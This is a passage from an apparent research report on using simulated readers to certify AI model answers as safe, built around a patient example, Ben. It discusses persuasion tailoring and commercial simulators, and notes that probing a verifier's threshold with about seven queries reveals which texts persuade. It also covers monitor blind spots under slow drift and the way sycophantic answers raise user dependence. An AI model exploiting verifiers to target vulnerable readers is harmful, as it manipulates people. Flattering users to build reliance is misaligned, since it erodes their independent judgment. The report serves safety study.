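An individual-level reader model would be most useful for tailoring messages, and the evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) treats the benefit as settled, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent, which would turn an even chance into 64 percent. But the experiment compared GPT-4, which had facts about its opponent, with human debaters who had none, so the figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the facts.

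Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal data in their 2025 study and found an average gain of 0.43 points, with no method gaining more than one point. Thin profiles probably don't explain the small gain, since the data included each person's own account of why they held their opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this work, cites other large studies that found little gain over a strong generic prompt.

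Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader's type beat generic ones in only one of two studies, while appeals tailored to a different type did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader with a poor model of Ben might therefore do better with no model of him, and today's digital twins are poor models of individuals.

An average gain of 0.43 points could include a large gain among a few people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned to single out the 2 percent of simulated users who were easy to manipulate. No one has run a comparable experiment on real people.

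### Simulated audiences on the market

Firms already sell simulated audiences. Joon Park, who led the study that simulated 1,052 interviewed people, founded Simile with other Stanford researchers. The company raised $100 million in February 2026, and *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reported a further $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. According to *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (Observer, 2026), the pharmacy chain CVS uses Simile for simulated focus groups, the pollster Gallup uses it to build digital panels, and Simile's models draw on data from hundreds of thousands of people who signed up for its studies.

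Simulators of human behavior also have a market outside consumer research. *The Human Layer of AI*, by Simile investor Bain Capital Ventures, includes politics among the fields the technology could transform. *How Public Affairs Teams Can Pressure-Test Messages Faster*, by the public affairs firm The Herald Group, advertises AI-built personas for predicting how different segments of the public would react to a client's message. Company pages like these are good evidence that such products are for sale, but they don't reliably establish whether the products work.

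Covert use is harder to document. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now have chatbots exchange texts with voters and others. This doesn't require a reader model, so the reports show demand for automated persuasion but not that anyone tests it on simulated targets first. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes what such testing might involve. A "shadow twin" is a model of someone built without their knowledge, for example from purchased data or workplace monitoring, and a main reason to build one is to influence that person. The paper argues that this is plausible because the data already exist, but it does not report a case.

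### Why a tighter bound helps a persuader

A verifier can approve the tablet answer for Ana and block it for Ben only if the developer has learned to tell such users apart. The herbal company would be able to use the same distinction to choose whom to write to. Each refinement that lets a verifier block fewer harmless answers, whether a finer split of readers or a narrower range for each text, also helps a persuader learn what works on whom.

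A readable model may be more useful to both auditors and persuaders. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates a person in a persuasive dialogue by splitting each message into separate claims, updating an explicit network of beliefs, and putting the result into words. An auditor could inspect the network for mistakes, and a persuader could use it to find the belief they most need to change. *OdysSim* (2026), which presents a model trained to simulate human behavior in general, lists manipulative dialogue at scale among the possible misuses and attributes the risk to the same fidelity that makes the model useful.

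### Restricting access and output

A developer could keep the reader model private, as Hackenburg and colleagues do with most of their 2026 transcripts, partly because someone could train persuasion models on transcripts labeled with their effects. Privacy would keep the best models from casual users, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, also predicted the survey experiments well, and Hewitt and colleagues offer a public web demo of their forecasts. Privacy also wouldn't stop the model's owner from using it to manipulate people, and a company that runs an assistant has its own reasons to want its users to subscribe, stay longer or buy something.

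Another proposal is to let developers simulate only populations. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) distinguishes simulators that forecast a group's average from those that forecast what a particular user will do, which requires matching personas to real users. Allowing only the first kind would protect Ben from a message written for him. On current evidence, though, persuaders would lose little, because most of their measured gain comes from choosing text that works on people in general. The verifier would lose much more, because a population average had hidden Ben's risk.

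The system could also release only a verdict, so that outsiders learn whether the verifier blocked a text but cannot rank the texts it approved. A verdict reveals more when the bound is tighter. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts really do lead too many readers to stop their tablets. If a loose model blocks 500 texts, including those 10, the herbal company learns almost nothing, since only 2 percent of the blocked texts would work. If a tight model blocks 12, the company gets a short list on which 10 texts would work. The developer would have to limit how many texts anyone can submit. It would also have to fix the threshold, because someone who could vary it would need only about seven yes-or-no answers to find a probability to within one percentage point.

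The verdict-only system seems the most useful of these restrictions because it does not hinder the verifier. It protects only against outsiders, since the developer still has the full model on its servers.

### Commercial incentives

Safety researchers add little risk by modeling the average behavior of consumers and voters, since companies will probably build such models anyway, given the money already going into Simile and its competitors. This argument is much weaker for the parts of a reader model that only a safety proof needs. A company testing an advertisement has little reason to find out which sentence would persuade one reader in 100,000 that their doctor is poisoning them. A verifier needs to know this, and also needs data on which readers are vulnerable and what they did afterward. Safety work could therefore create the most dangerous part of the model, which companies might never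 have funded.

### Legal limits

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

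If the herbal company's chatbot told Ben that his tablets were useless, the ban would probably apply, because the claim is deceptive and untreated high blood pressure is a serious harm. The case is harder if the chatbot's sentences are all true and the company picked them because a simulator predicted that they would make him stop taking the tablets. Ordinary advertisers also choose true facts for their effect, and the AI in the 2026 persuasion experiments won mainly by supplying more claims, which "subliminal" and "deceptive" do not describe well. Reluctance to take a tablet is also not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

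Enforcing the ban depends on evidence that the simulator makes easy to hide. A regulator investigating Ben's case would see one message that looks harmless. The proof of intent would be the drafts the company rejected and the score the simulator gave each one, so requiring companies to keep those records would make the ban easier to enforce. This requirement would not help against an influence operation run from a country that refuses to cooperate.

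## Readers who change after the model is fitted

Developers fit a reader model to people's past reactions, then use it to predict how later readers will react. If people change in between, the model no longer describes the assistant's readers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem with self-driving cars. A million miles without a test driver stepping in suggests a low failure rate, but if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the assessment may stop holding even though the cars are the same. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that such shifts will occur, because using powerful AI tends to create new situations. They present this as a weakness of testing, but a reader model fitted to past data has the same weakness.

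### Three causes of change

Suppose a developer fitted K in 2024 and finds in 2026 that twice as many people stop their tablets after reading the same plain answer about tiredness. The population may have changed for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as more older people using chatbots. Individual users may have learned from using AI in general, as Ben would if another chatbot had given him bad advice. Or the assistant may have changed its users, perhaps by agreeing with them so often that they now take its remarks as permission.

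Comparisons can separate these causes. If today's first-time users react differently from the first-time users of 2024, the population has changed. If long-standing users react differently from today's first-time users, either they have learned something or they are the kind of people who keep using the assistant. Isolating the assistant's effect requires randomly assigning some people to use it and others to use a different one or none.

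In principle, K can stay correct as Ben learns. The state s includes his trust in the assistant, so if his trust changes, he moves to a different s, for which K already has a forecast. In practice, models work from a profile with a few facts about him, and a change in anything the profile omits looks like a change in K.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Refitting then follows the rule

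θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(Z; θ),

where Z is a data point, such as a reader and what they did, and ℓ is the model's loss on it. The developer puts the current model into use, collects the data that result, and fits the next model to them. A *stable point* is a model that this step leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces.

Let θ be the percentage of readers the model expects to stop after the plain answer. When θ is higher, the verifier makes the assistant put more warnings into its other answers about medicines, and after months of these warnings fewer readers stop after the plain answer. Each month the developer measures the actual rate and sets θ to match it. As an invented example, suppose the rate is 6 − 0.5θ if readers respond weakly to the warnings and 8.8 − 1.2θ if they respond strongly. The stable point is 4 percent in both cases.

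| Forecast (percent) | Start | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 | Refit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 5 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
| Strong response | 5 | 2.8 | 5.44 | 2.27 | 6.07 | 1.51 |

With the weak response, the forecast settles at 4 percent. With the strong one, the forecast swings more and more widely until it alternates between 0 and 8.8 percent. Whenever the forecast is 0, the assistant gives no extra warnings and 8.8 percent of readers stop.

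Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is the most that the distribution can move per unit change in θ, γ is how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.5 in the weak case and 1.2 in the strong one. The theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution. With samples, their version requires ε to be below half of γ/β, and the samples have to be large enough.

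In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is always 1 if the forecast is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so refitting makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A verifier with a hard limit can create a similar jump. If the limit is 1 percent, for example, readers may get very different answers for forecasts of 0.99 and 1.01 percent.

The forecast is accurate at a stable point, but the outcome can still be bad. If people learn to ignore repeated warnings, the rate might be 2 + 0.5θ. Repeated refitting then moves the forecast from 2 percent to 3, then 3.5, and toward 4, where it is correct but twice as many people stop as at the start. The theory also assumes that using the same model again produces the same distribution, which is doubtful when people remember the first time.

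### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem. He argued that relationships estimated under one government policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adjust their expectations when the policy changes. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Past data suggested that governments could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but once firms and workers expected the inflation, most of the benefit disappeared.

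Certifying an assistant is a change of policy in this sense. A developer might fit the reader model to people who know that chatbots make mistakes and who sometimes check what they read. Once these people hear that a verifier approves every answer, they have less reason to check.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from quantities that policy does not affect, such as people's preferences. Unlike trust in the assistant, the rate of memory decay in ACT-R is a plausible candidate for models of readers, since a certificate is unlikely to change it.

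### Changes in judgment and vocabulary

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how a bias passed from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. A new group of people then gave their own judgment of each set before seeing the network's. They chose "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the network and 56.3 percent while working with it, reaching 61.4 percent in the last block of trials.

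When other people's answers replaced the network's, there was no reliable change (50.6 to 51.5 percent). An accurate algorithm improved people's judgment in a different task, so contact with AI doesn't always worsen it. The experiments used faces and moving dots in a single session, so they provide little evidence of how long such changes last or how large they would be for text.

The network exaggerated people's bias because their answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3 percent bias toward "sad", it reproduced that bias. When the labels were random except for the same bias, it called every set sad. Reactions to text are noisy too, so a simulator that always returns the most likely reaction could exaggerate a small tendency in the same way. One that returns probabilities should be less prone to this.

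Changes in vocabulary provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The updated version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation, with data to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favors, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15 percent below, after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had mostly stopped using it. A forecast that extended the trend in early 2024 would have gotten the direction wrong.

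*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise of AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but acknowledges that its data cannot show what would have happened without language models. The comparison words in the podcast study address this, as does an experiment that Yakura and colleagues ran with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures using the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 3 percent had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment did not measure how people react to the words they read.

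### Trust, reliance and resistance

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Reliance on the model started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the model 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Participants without that feedback followed the consistently right model 38 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 48 percent.

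High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so Ben gets almost no feedback on advice about his tablets. If a model were fitted to a task where people soon find out whether the advice was right, it would predict that he becomes more careful after bad advice, but he probably would not.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model once a day for five days. People rated the model as increasingly competent, useful and close to them, whether or not it had personal information about them. Their willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 standard deviations a session, or about a third of a standard deviation between the first day and the fifth. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. The study had no group without AI, so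 repeated questioning may explain part of the change, and about one person in ten dropped out. Even so, a reader model fitted to first conversations, which are what many persuasion experiments would supply, may not describe how the same people respond by the fifth.

Flattering, agreeable answers from an AI assistant increased users' trust and dependence in a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, summarized in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on opinion mostly faded, so lasting change in readers may require repeated contact.

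Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) released data in *Talk2AI* that could show how quickly a reader model becomes less accurate. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same language model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and reported after each one how far their opinion had moved. A developer could fit a simulator to the first week and test it on the fourth. The result would describe persistent users, since 2,644 people registered and only 770 had all four conversations.

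Resistance to AI text is harder to measure. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers, collected around the start of March 2026. In 4.4 percent of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and at most 6 percent in every other category. These figures come from a single date, so they can't show a trend, but later studies can compare against them.

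Researchers disagree about whether experience makes people better at recognizing AI text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites a study in which the majority vote of five people who regularly used language models for writing misclassified only one of 300 articles. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who used language models often did no better than others. People may learn more from writing with a model than from just using one, and five selected annotators are a poor guide to the public. Ben already knows that an AI wrote his answer, so this skill matters more for articles and posts than for his conversation.

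### Too optimistic or too cautious

A change in readers can make the same model too optimistic about one text and too cautious about another.

| Change since fitting | Texts whose risk the old model underestimates | Texts whose risk it overestimates |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in the assistant | A mistaken answer, or a true one that Ben takes as permission to stop | "Keep taking the tablet" |
| Less trust in the assistant | Any answer made safe by a warning | A mistaken answer that fewer people now act on |
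| Less willingness to ask other people | "Ring your pharmacist before you change anything" | None obvious |
| Habit of skipping familiar warnings | An answer that ends with the standard warning | None obvious |

The evidence is best for the first and third rows, and comes mainly from the five-day study and the advice experiments. If both rows apply, the plain answer about tiredness and the version with the pharmacist line are each more dangerous than the model predicts. An assistant that searches for drafts the verifier will approve would tend to find texts whose risk the old model underestimates.

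### Dated data and scheduled refitting

A developer can record the date of each response and how much the person had used AI by then. It can fit a model to the responses from 2024 and measure how much the model's error grows on those from 2025 and 2026. This is harder with a simulator built on a language model, because the language model learned from text written over many years. If most of that text predates chatbots, the simulator may imitate readers who had never used one.

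Refitting the model on a schedule keeps it closer to current readers. But as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, readers shift again after each refit, so the model in use is no longer the best one.

Smaller updates can prevent the swings in the strong-response example. If the developer moves the forecast only halfway to the measured rate, it goes from 5 to 3.9 to 4.01 and settles. Perdomo and colleagues also prove convergence for small updates, but their proof requires a stricter limit on ε, which this example exceeds. Smaller updates work here because a higher forecast lowers the rate through warnings. If people ignored repeated warnings so readily that each extra point in the forecast added 1.2 points to the rate, the forecast would keep climbing, and smaller updates would only slow it down.

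### What a monitor misses

A monitor compares the model's forecasts with what readers do. Suppose the model forecasts that 0.8 percent of readers will stop, and the developer follows 1,000 readers each month, so about eight should stop. An alarm set to sound at 15 or more would sound falsely about once in five years. If the true rate doubled to 1.6 percent, the alarm would have a 63 percent chance of sounding within one month and about an 86 percent chance within two.

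If the reaction affects one reader in 100,000, the same monitor would detect a case about once every eight years, or once every four if the rate doubled. Doing better would mean following as many people as studies of rare harms require.

A monitor can miss a slow change even when the reaction is common. If the rate climbs from 0.8 to 1.6 percent over two years, the expected number of people who react in a sample of 1,000 rises by about one every three months. A developer who refits the model every month and compares each month's readers with the latest version will see almost no difference, because the model's predicted rate rises too. Comparing readers with a frozen copy of the original model solves this.

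Most monitors would rely on conversation records, which, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, mostly leave out people's private beliefs and later decisions.

People often fail to notice how they have changed, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people became more willing to take the model's advice, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat, so tracking only those ratings would have missed the change.

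A monitor also gets no data on texts the verifier blocks, so it can detect when an approved answer has become dangerous but not when a blocked one has become safe. If the developer widens its safety margin after every alarm, the assistant will become steadily more restrictive.

### Guarantees that expire

A guarantee can state how long it lasts. If the model forecasts a rate K, the specification allows a limit L, and the true rate rises by at most δ a month, the guarantee holds for

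t = (L − K)/δ

months. With a forecast of 0.7 percent, a limit of 1 percent and a δ of 0.05 percentage points, it lasts six months. Tests of old models on newer data can suggest a value for δ, but they cannot prove that readers will go on changing at the same pace. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months of its release, so a δ estimated before then could have been far too low for the following year.

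A δ estimated from group averages is also a poor guide to Ben, who could lose his caution in one afternoon if the assistant correctly identified a problem his doctor had missed. A developer could set δ much higher to allow for readers like him, but the guarantee might then last only days.

Some events should end a guarantee before its expiry date, including an alarm from a monitor, a news story about the medicine and a new version of the assistant. The assistant then needs a fallback, such as a few dozen pharmacist-approved replies about common medicines. The readers of those replies change too, but there are few enough replies that the developer can measure the common reactions again.

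## Simulated societies and the spread of text

Following users for a month shows how they react to the assistant's answers, but not how other people react when users pass those answers on. Ben might paste the answer about tiredness into a group chat for people with high blood pressure, leave out the line about ringing the pharmacist, and add "I knew it." The verifier checked K(stopped | s, x) for Ben reading x, but it did not check the altered text that people in the chat receive from somebody they trust.

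Some harms arise only when many people act on the same advice. Suppose the assistant warns that pharmacies may run short of a medicine and suggests collecting the next packet early. This is sensible advice for one user, but if 50,000 users in the same city follow it in the same week, they empty the shelves and other patients go without. A model that correctly predicts how each reader will respond would still classify the advice as safe every time, unless its state includes how many other people have received it.

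The state s must therefore describe everyone at once, so the number of possible states grows very quickly with group size. If each person is either *taking* or *stopped*, a group of 20 has about a million possible states, and a group of 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can check that many one by one, so researchers usually run a simulated group forward and observe the result.

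### How a simulated society runs

Social scientists have simulated groups since the early 1970s with *agent-based models*, in which many simple programs follow if-then rules and react to one another. In the newer, *generative* kind, a language model playing a persona replaces the rules and brings the distortions of persona prompting with it. A simulation of the tablet answer might go like this:

1. *Profiles.* The program creates 1,000 people who take blood pressure tablets and gives each an age, a temperament and an opinion of doctors.
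2. *Memory.* Each agent has a record of what it has seen and done. Long simulations condense older entries into summaries.
3. *Network.* The program sets who follows or talks to whom, by copying a real network or generating one.
4. *Exposure rule.* A rule determines what each agent sees in a round. It may show everything the agent's contacts shared, or imitate a platform's recommendation algorithm.
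5. *Action.* The language model receives the profile, the memory and the visible posts, and picks what the agent does, such as ignoring a post, rewriting it, resharing it or stopping the tablets.
6. *Next round.* The program adds the new posts, updates the memories and applies the exposure rule again.

The profile, memory and action make up a reader model. The network and the exposure rule describe the platform, and even a perfect model of Ben would not include them.

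Joon Park and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *generative agents*, which lived in a small artificial town resembling The Sims, passed on news and formed relationships. Larooij and Törnberg report in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) that Park's team tested the agents by interviewing them and having crowd workers rate how believable the answers were. Later platforms are larger. OASIS (2024) simulates social media with up to a million agents, and AgentSociety (2025) gives a large population lasting identities, memories and relationships.

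### 8.3 billion profiles

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of simulated people, with 8.3 billion profiles, about one for every person alive, and up to 1,290 attributes per profile. For synthetic profiles, the program draws one attribute at a time, taking account of related ones it has already drawn, to avoid contradictions such as a native English speaker who knows no English.

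The team released about a million profiles, of which 599,847 come from human sources. More than half of those come from Wikipedia biographies, which cover an unusual set of people. The team chose the 400,000 synthetic profiles to bring the release closer to world figures for age, region, gender and urban living, but did not do this for the other attributes.

MatrAIx is large, but it does not simulate a society because its agents never interact with one another. In each of 18,189 trials, an agent worked alone with a survey, a chatbot, a website or an app. The paper deliberately leaves worlds with interacting agents out of scope.

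In Li and colleagues' first validation test, agents showed or correctly withheld an assigned trait, such as using emoji or telling stories, in 366 of 400 trials, according to a language model judge. Agents running on GPT-5.6 did so only 317 times and never produced the long-winded answers that some profiles called for. In the second test, six people rated how well 100 profiles matched their sources, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. Neither test compares an agent with a real user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not establish that the agents withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

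### When a text keeps spreading

Suppose everyone has 20 contacts, each reader reshares a text with probability p, and a reshare reaches all 20. Each reader then leads to an average of

R = 20p

new readers. Starting from one reader, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. With p at 4.5 percent, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 readers. With p at 5.5 percent, R is 1.1, so each round is on average 10 percent larger than the one before and the sum has no limit.

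In a finite group, growth slows as the text reaches people who have already read it. If a million people have randomly chosen contacts, a text that takes off at 5.5 percent reaches about 176,000 of them. A simulator whose estimate is one percentage point too low would forecast ten readers. By comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 misplaced about six answers in a hundred on opinion surveys. Smaller errors matter too, because the expected total at 4.9 percent is 50 readers.

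Averages also predict single cases poorly. At 5.5 percent, a text that starts with one reader dies out about 99 times in 100, usually because that reader doesn't reshare it. But if the assistant gives the answer to 100 people in separate communities, there is a 64 percent chance that it keeps spreading in at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts. Suppose instead that nine people in ten have 10 contacts and one in ten has 110, so the average is still 20. Someone with 110 contacts is eleven times as likely as someone with 10 to be among another person's contacts, so the people a reshare reaches have 65 contacts on average. At 4.5 percent, R is then about 2.9 and the text can spread widely. A developer who knew p exactly but used the average number of contacts would wrongly conclude that it can't.

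It also assumes that p stays the same however many contacts have shared the text. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this on agents running on a small open model. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, agents shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, agents shared it 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

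Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents. On one kind of network, 5.9 to 20.6 percent of agents had to start with a post for it to reach half the network, depending on the post. A standard theory of cascades predicted the full simulations well when given the measured responses, but a version that ignored the number of contacts did not. A verifier could use the same approach to calculate a text's spread without simulating a society, but the responses are difficult to get. The researchers asked the model 200 times for every combination of post, contacts and shares, and the prompt told it to act as a user who wants to maximize engagement. Real people see a post for the first time only once, and Baumann and Starnini point out that people's responses can rarely be measured directly outside small experiments.

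### Simulated and observed cascades

Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, compared simulations with the real cascades of four posts on Bluesky, a social network whose follower lists and reshares are public. Three of the posts were hateful in coded language, and one was harmless entertainment commentary. Each had between about 2,200 and 4,000 reshares.

In one test, every simulated user who saw a post reshared it. Even then, the hateful posts reached only 8 to 24 percent of their real size, while the harmless one reached 87 percent. A better reader model could not have made the hateful posts spread further, because the simulated users saw only what the people they followed had shared. Huang suggests that real users mostly came across the hateful posts through the platform's recommendation feeds.

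The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a pilot, Huang asked agents to play a user and decide whether to reshare a post. The models' safety training led them to refuse, so the harmless post spread widely while the hateful ones barely spread, the opposite of what the simulation was meant to reproduce. Asking for the probability that the user would reshare reduced the refusals.

With that prompt, 98 to 100 percent of the simulated resharers of hateful posts were hostile to the group concerned, close to the real 97 to 100 percent. The real figure was easy to match because the network contained only people who had actually reshared the post, nearly all of them hostile. Simple rules that did not use the post's text came slightly closer. The agents did react to content, since they showed no hostility when the post was harmless. But the experiment could not test whether they recognize people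 who see a post and don't reshare it, which determines p.

OASIS repeated an experiment on conformity with simulated users, giving comments an initial like or dislike and checking whether other users followed. The agents followed the initial rating more than people had in the original experiment, so agents like these would probably exaggerate how fast a text spreads once a few people have shared it.

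OASIS also produced group polarization, and FPS, a simulator of misinformation, found that false political news spread faster than false news on other topics. Both results match earlier findings about people, but they are weak evidence that the simulations work, because the language models may have learned those findings from their training text, as the Columbia twins seem to have done with the default effect.

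### Weak validation

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent human behavior. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as the researchers, crowd workers or another language model judging whether the agents seemed believable. None carried out the sensitivity analysis that would show which settings most affect the results.

Most of these studies relied on a single run, partly because of cost. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) estimates that a full simulation with thousands of users and posts would take millions of calls to a language model. But in the example where p is 5.5 percent, the text would die out in 99 of every 100 single runs that start from one reader.

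Larooij and Törnberg also criticize the more rigorous studies for checking the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate a platform to test a recommendation algorithm often compare the style of the simulated posts with that of real ones. But the algorithm's effect depends on when and how users react to one another, and comparing style is a poor test of whether the simulation gets those reactions right.

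Their search for studies ended in March 2025, and the field has grown since. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes the validation methods as nascent, and a position paper from May 2026 is titled *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

### Five people in an office

In a simulated society, habits and rumors need days or weeks of simulated time to develop. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang et al., September 2026) compares simulated office days with real ones. The researchers filmed a shared office for a working week with 11 cameras and labeled when people were using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or out of the room. They then simulated the five people who appeared most, with six ways of describing them to the agents. The table shows results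 for three of these methods, averaged over three language models.

| What guided the agent | Error in time use (0 is a perfect match) | Switches of activity per day | Variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | 14 | 0.058 |
| Persona written by the person | 0.24 | 16 | 0.043 |
| Statistics from the person's recordings | 0.01 | 65 | 0.018 |
| (Real people) | n/a | 27 | 0.097 |

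Personas that people wrote about themselves made the agents' use of time no more realistic than a name and pronouns did. Statistics on how often each person did each activity, and which activity followed it, nearly eliminated the error in time use, partly because the researchers took the statistics from the same recordings they tested against. But these agents switched activity more than twice as often as the real people, and their days were too similar.

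The error looked smaller on every measure of how activities were distributed when the researchers pooled the five people's data before comparing. Because the data cover only five people in one office, the figures are weak evidence about anyone else.

Taking a tablet is also a daily routine. A simulated Ben and the real Ben might each take 27 tablets in 30 days, but the simulated Ben might miss three scattered days while the real Ben misses three in a row. Monthly totals would not show this difference, though a gap of several days may be more dangerous than scattered misses.

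### Why more agents don't help

An error that all the simulated people share stays the same size as a survey grows, but it increases in a simulated society, because each round builds on the last. If p is really 5.5 percent, the expected number of new readers in the tenth round is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6. A simulator with p at 4.5 percent gives 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, which is too low by a factor of seven.

Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share errors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites reviews that found agents converging toward an "average persona". MatrAIx shows how large shared errors can be. When three language models each played the same set of simulated users, the share choosing a paid plan on one product page ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 percent, depending on the model. With roughly 1,000 users per model, chance would account for only a few points of that range. A developer who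 used only one of the models would have had a precise figure and no sign of the error.

Li and colleagues also warn that when simulated users run on the same model as the product they are testing, a favorable result may mean only that the model recognized and preferred its own writing. In a simulated group chat about the assistant's answer, every member might have this preference, and nobody would object.

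### Finding failures and comparing interventions

Simulated societies can still expose possible failures, as simulated users do in safety tests. If simulated patients keep quoting the sentence about tiredness but not the one about the pharmacist, the developer can put both facts in one sentence so that users are less likely to quote one without the other.

Simulations can also compare interventions before anyone tries them on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives agents profiles drawn from real demographic data, shows them real posts from X, and tests whether changing the number, position or source of news posts increases engagement with them.

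As with single messages, a simulator can rank two interventions correctly when neither is good enough. Suppose the true reshare rate is 5.5 percent for the plain answer and 5.2 percent for a version with the pharmacist line, and the simulator puts both one percentage point too low. It then forecasts 10 readers for the plain answer and about 6 for the other version, when in fact both can keep spreading.

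The ranking fails if agents react to the intervention itself differently from people. In Huang's simulations, adding a warning label made one hateful cascade 29 to 48 percent larger, whatever the label's wording or position, but hardly changed another. Huang connects the growth to the *implied truth effect*, in which warnings on some headlines make people more likely to believe those without warnings. That effect doesn't explain why a labeled post would spread further, because it concerns posts without a label. The language model's response to a warning in its prompt could equally be the cause. Huang presents the results on interventions as hypotheses for platforms to test.

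To test a simulator's predictions about how a label affects the spread of text, a platform would have to assign whole communities at random to see the label or not, and keep reshares between communities rare. If it instead showed the label to a random half of its users, people in the two halves would reshare to one another, and the comparison would understate or distort the label's effect on spread. A trial with 40 communities provides something close to 40 observations, even if a million people take part.

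## Whether a learned simulator can support a sound proof

Suppose a verifier proves that, in the simulator, Ben has at most a one-in-a-million chance of stopping his tablets after reading a certain answer. Even if the proof is correct, the real Ben may be far more likely to stop. A computer can check the proof, but a guarantee for him also requires the simulator to be close enough to real readers for the result to carry over, and only evidence about people can support that.

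### Adding the simulator's error to the bound

Total variation distance (TVD), the share of misplaced answers, also limits how far two distributions can disagree about any single event. Let K be the real distribution of Ben's reactions to a text, K̂ the simulator's, and H the set of harmful reactions. Then

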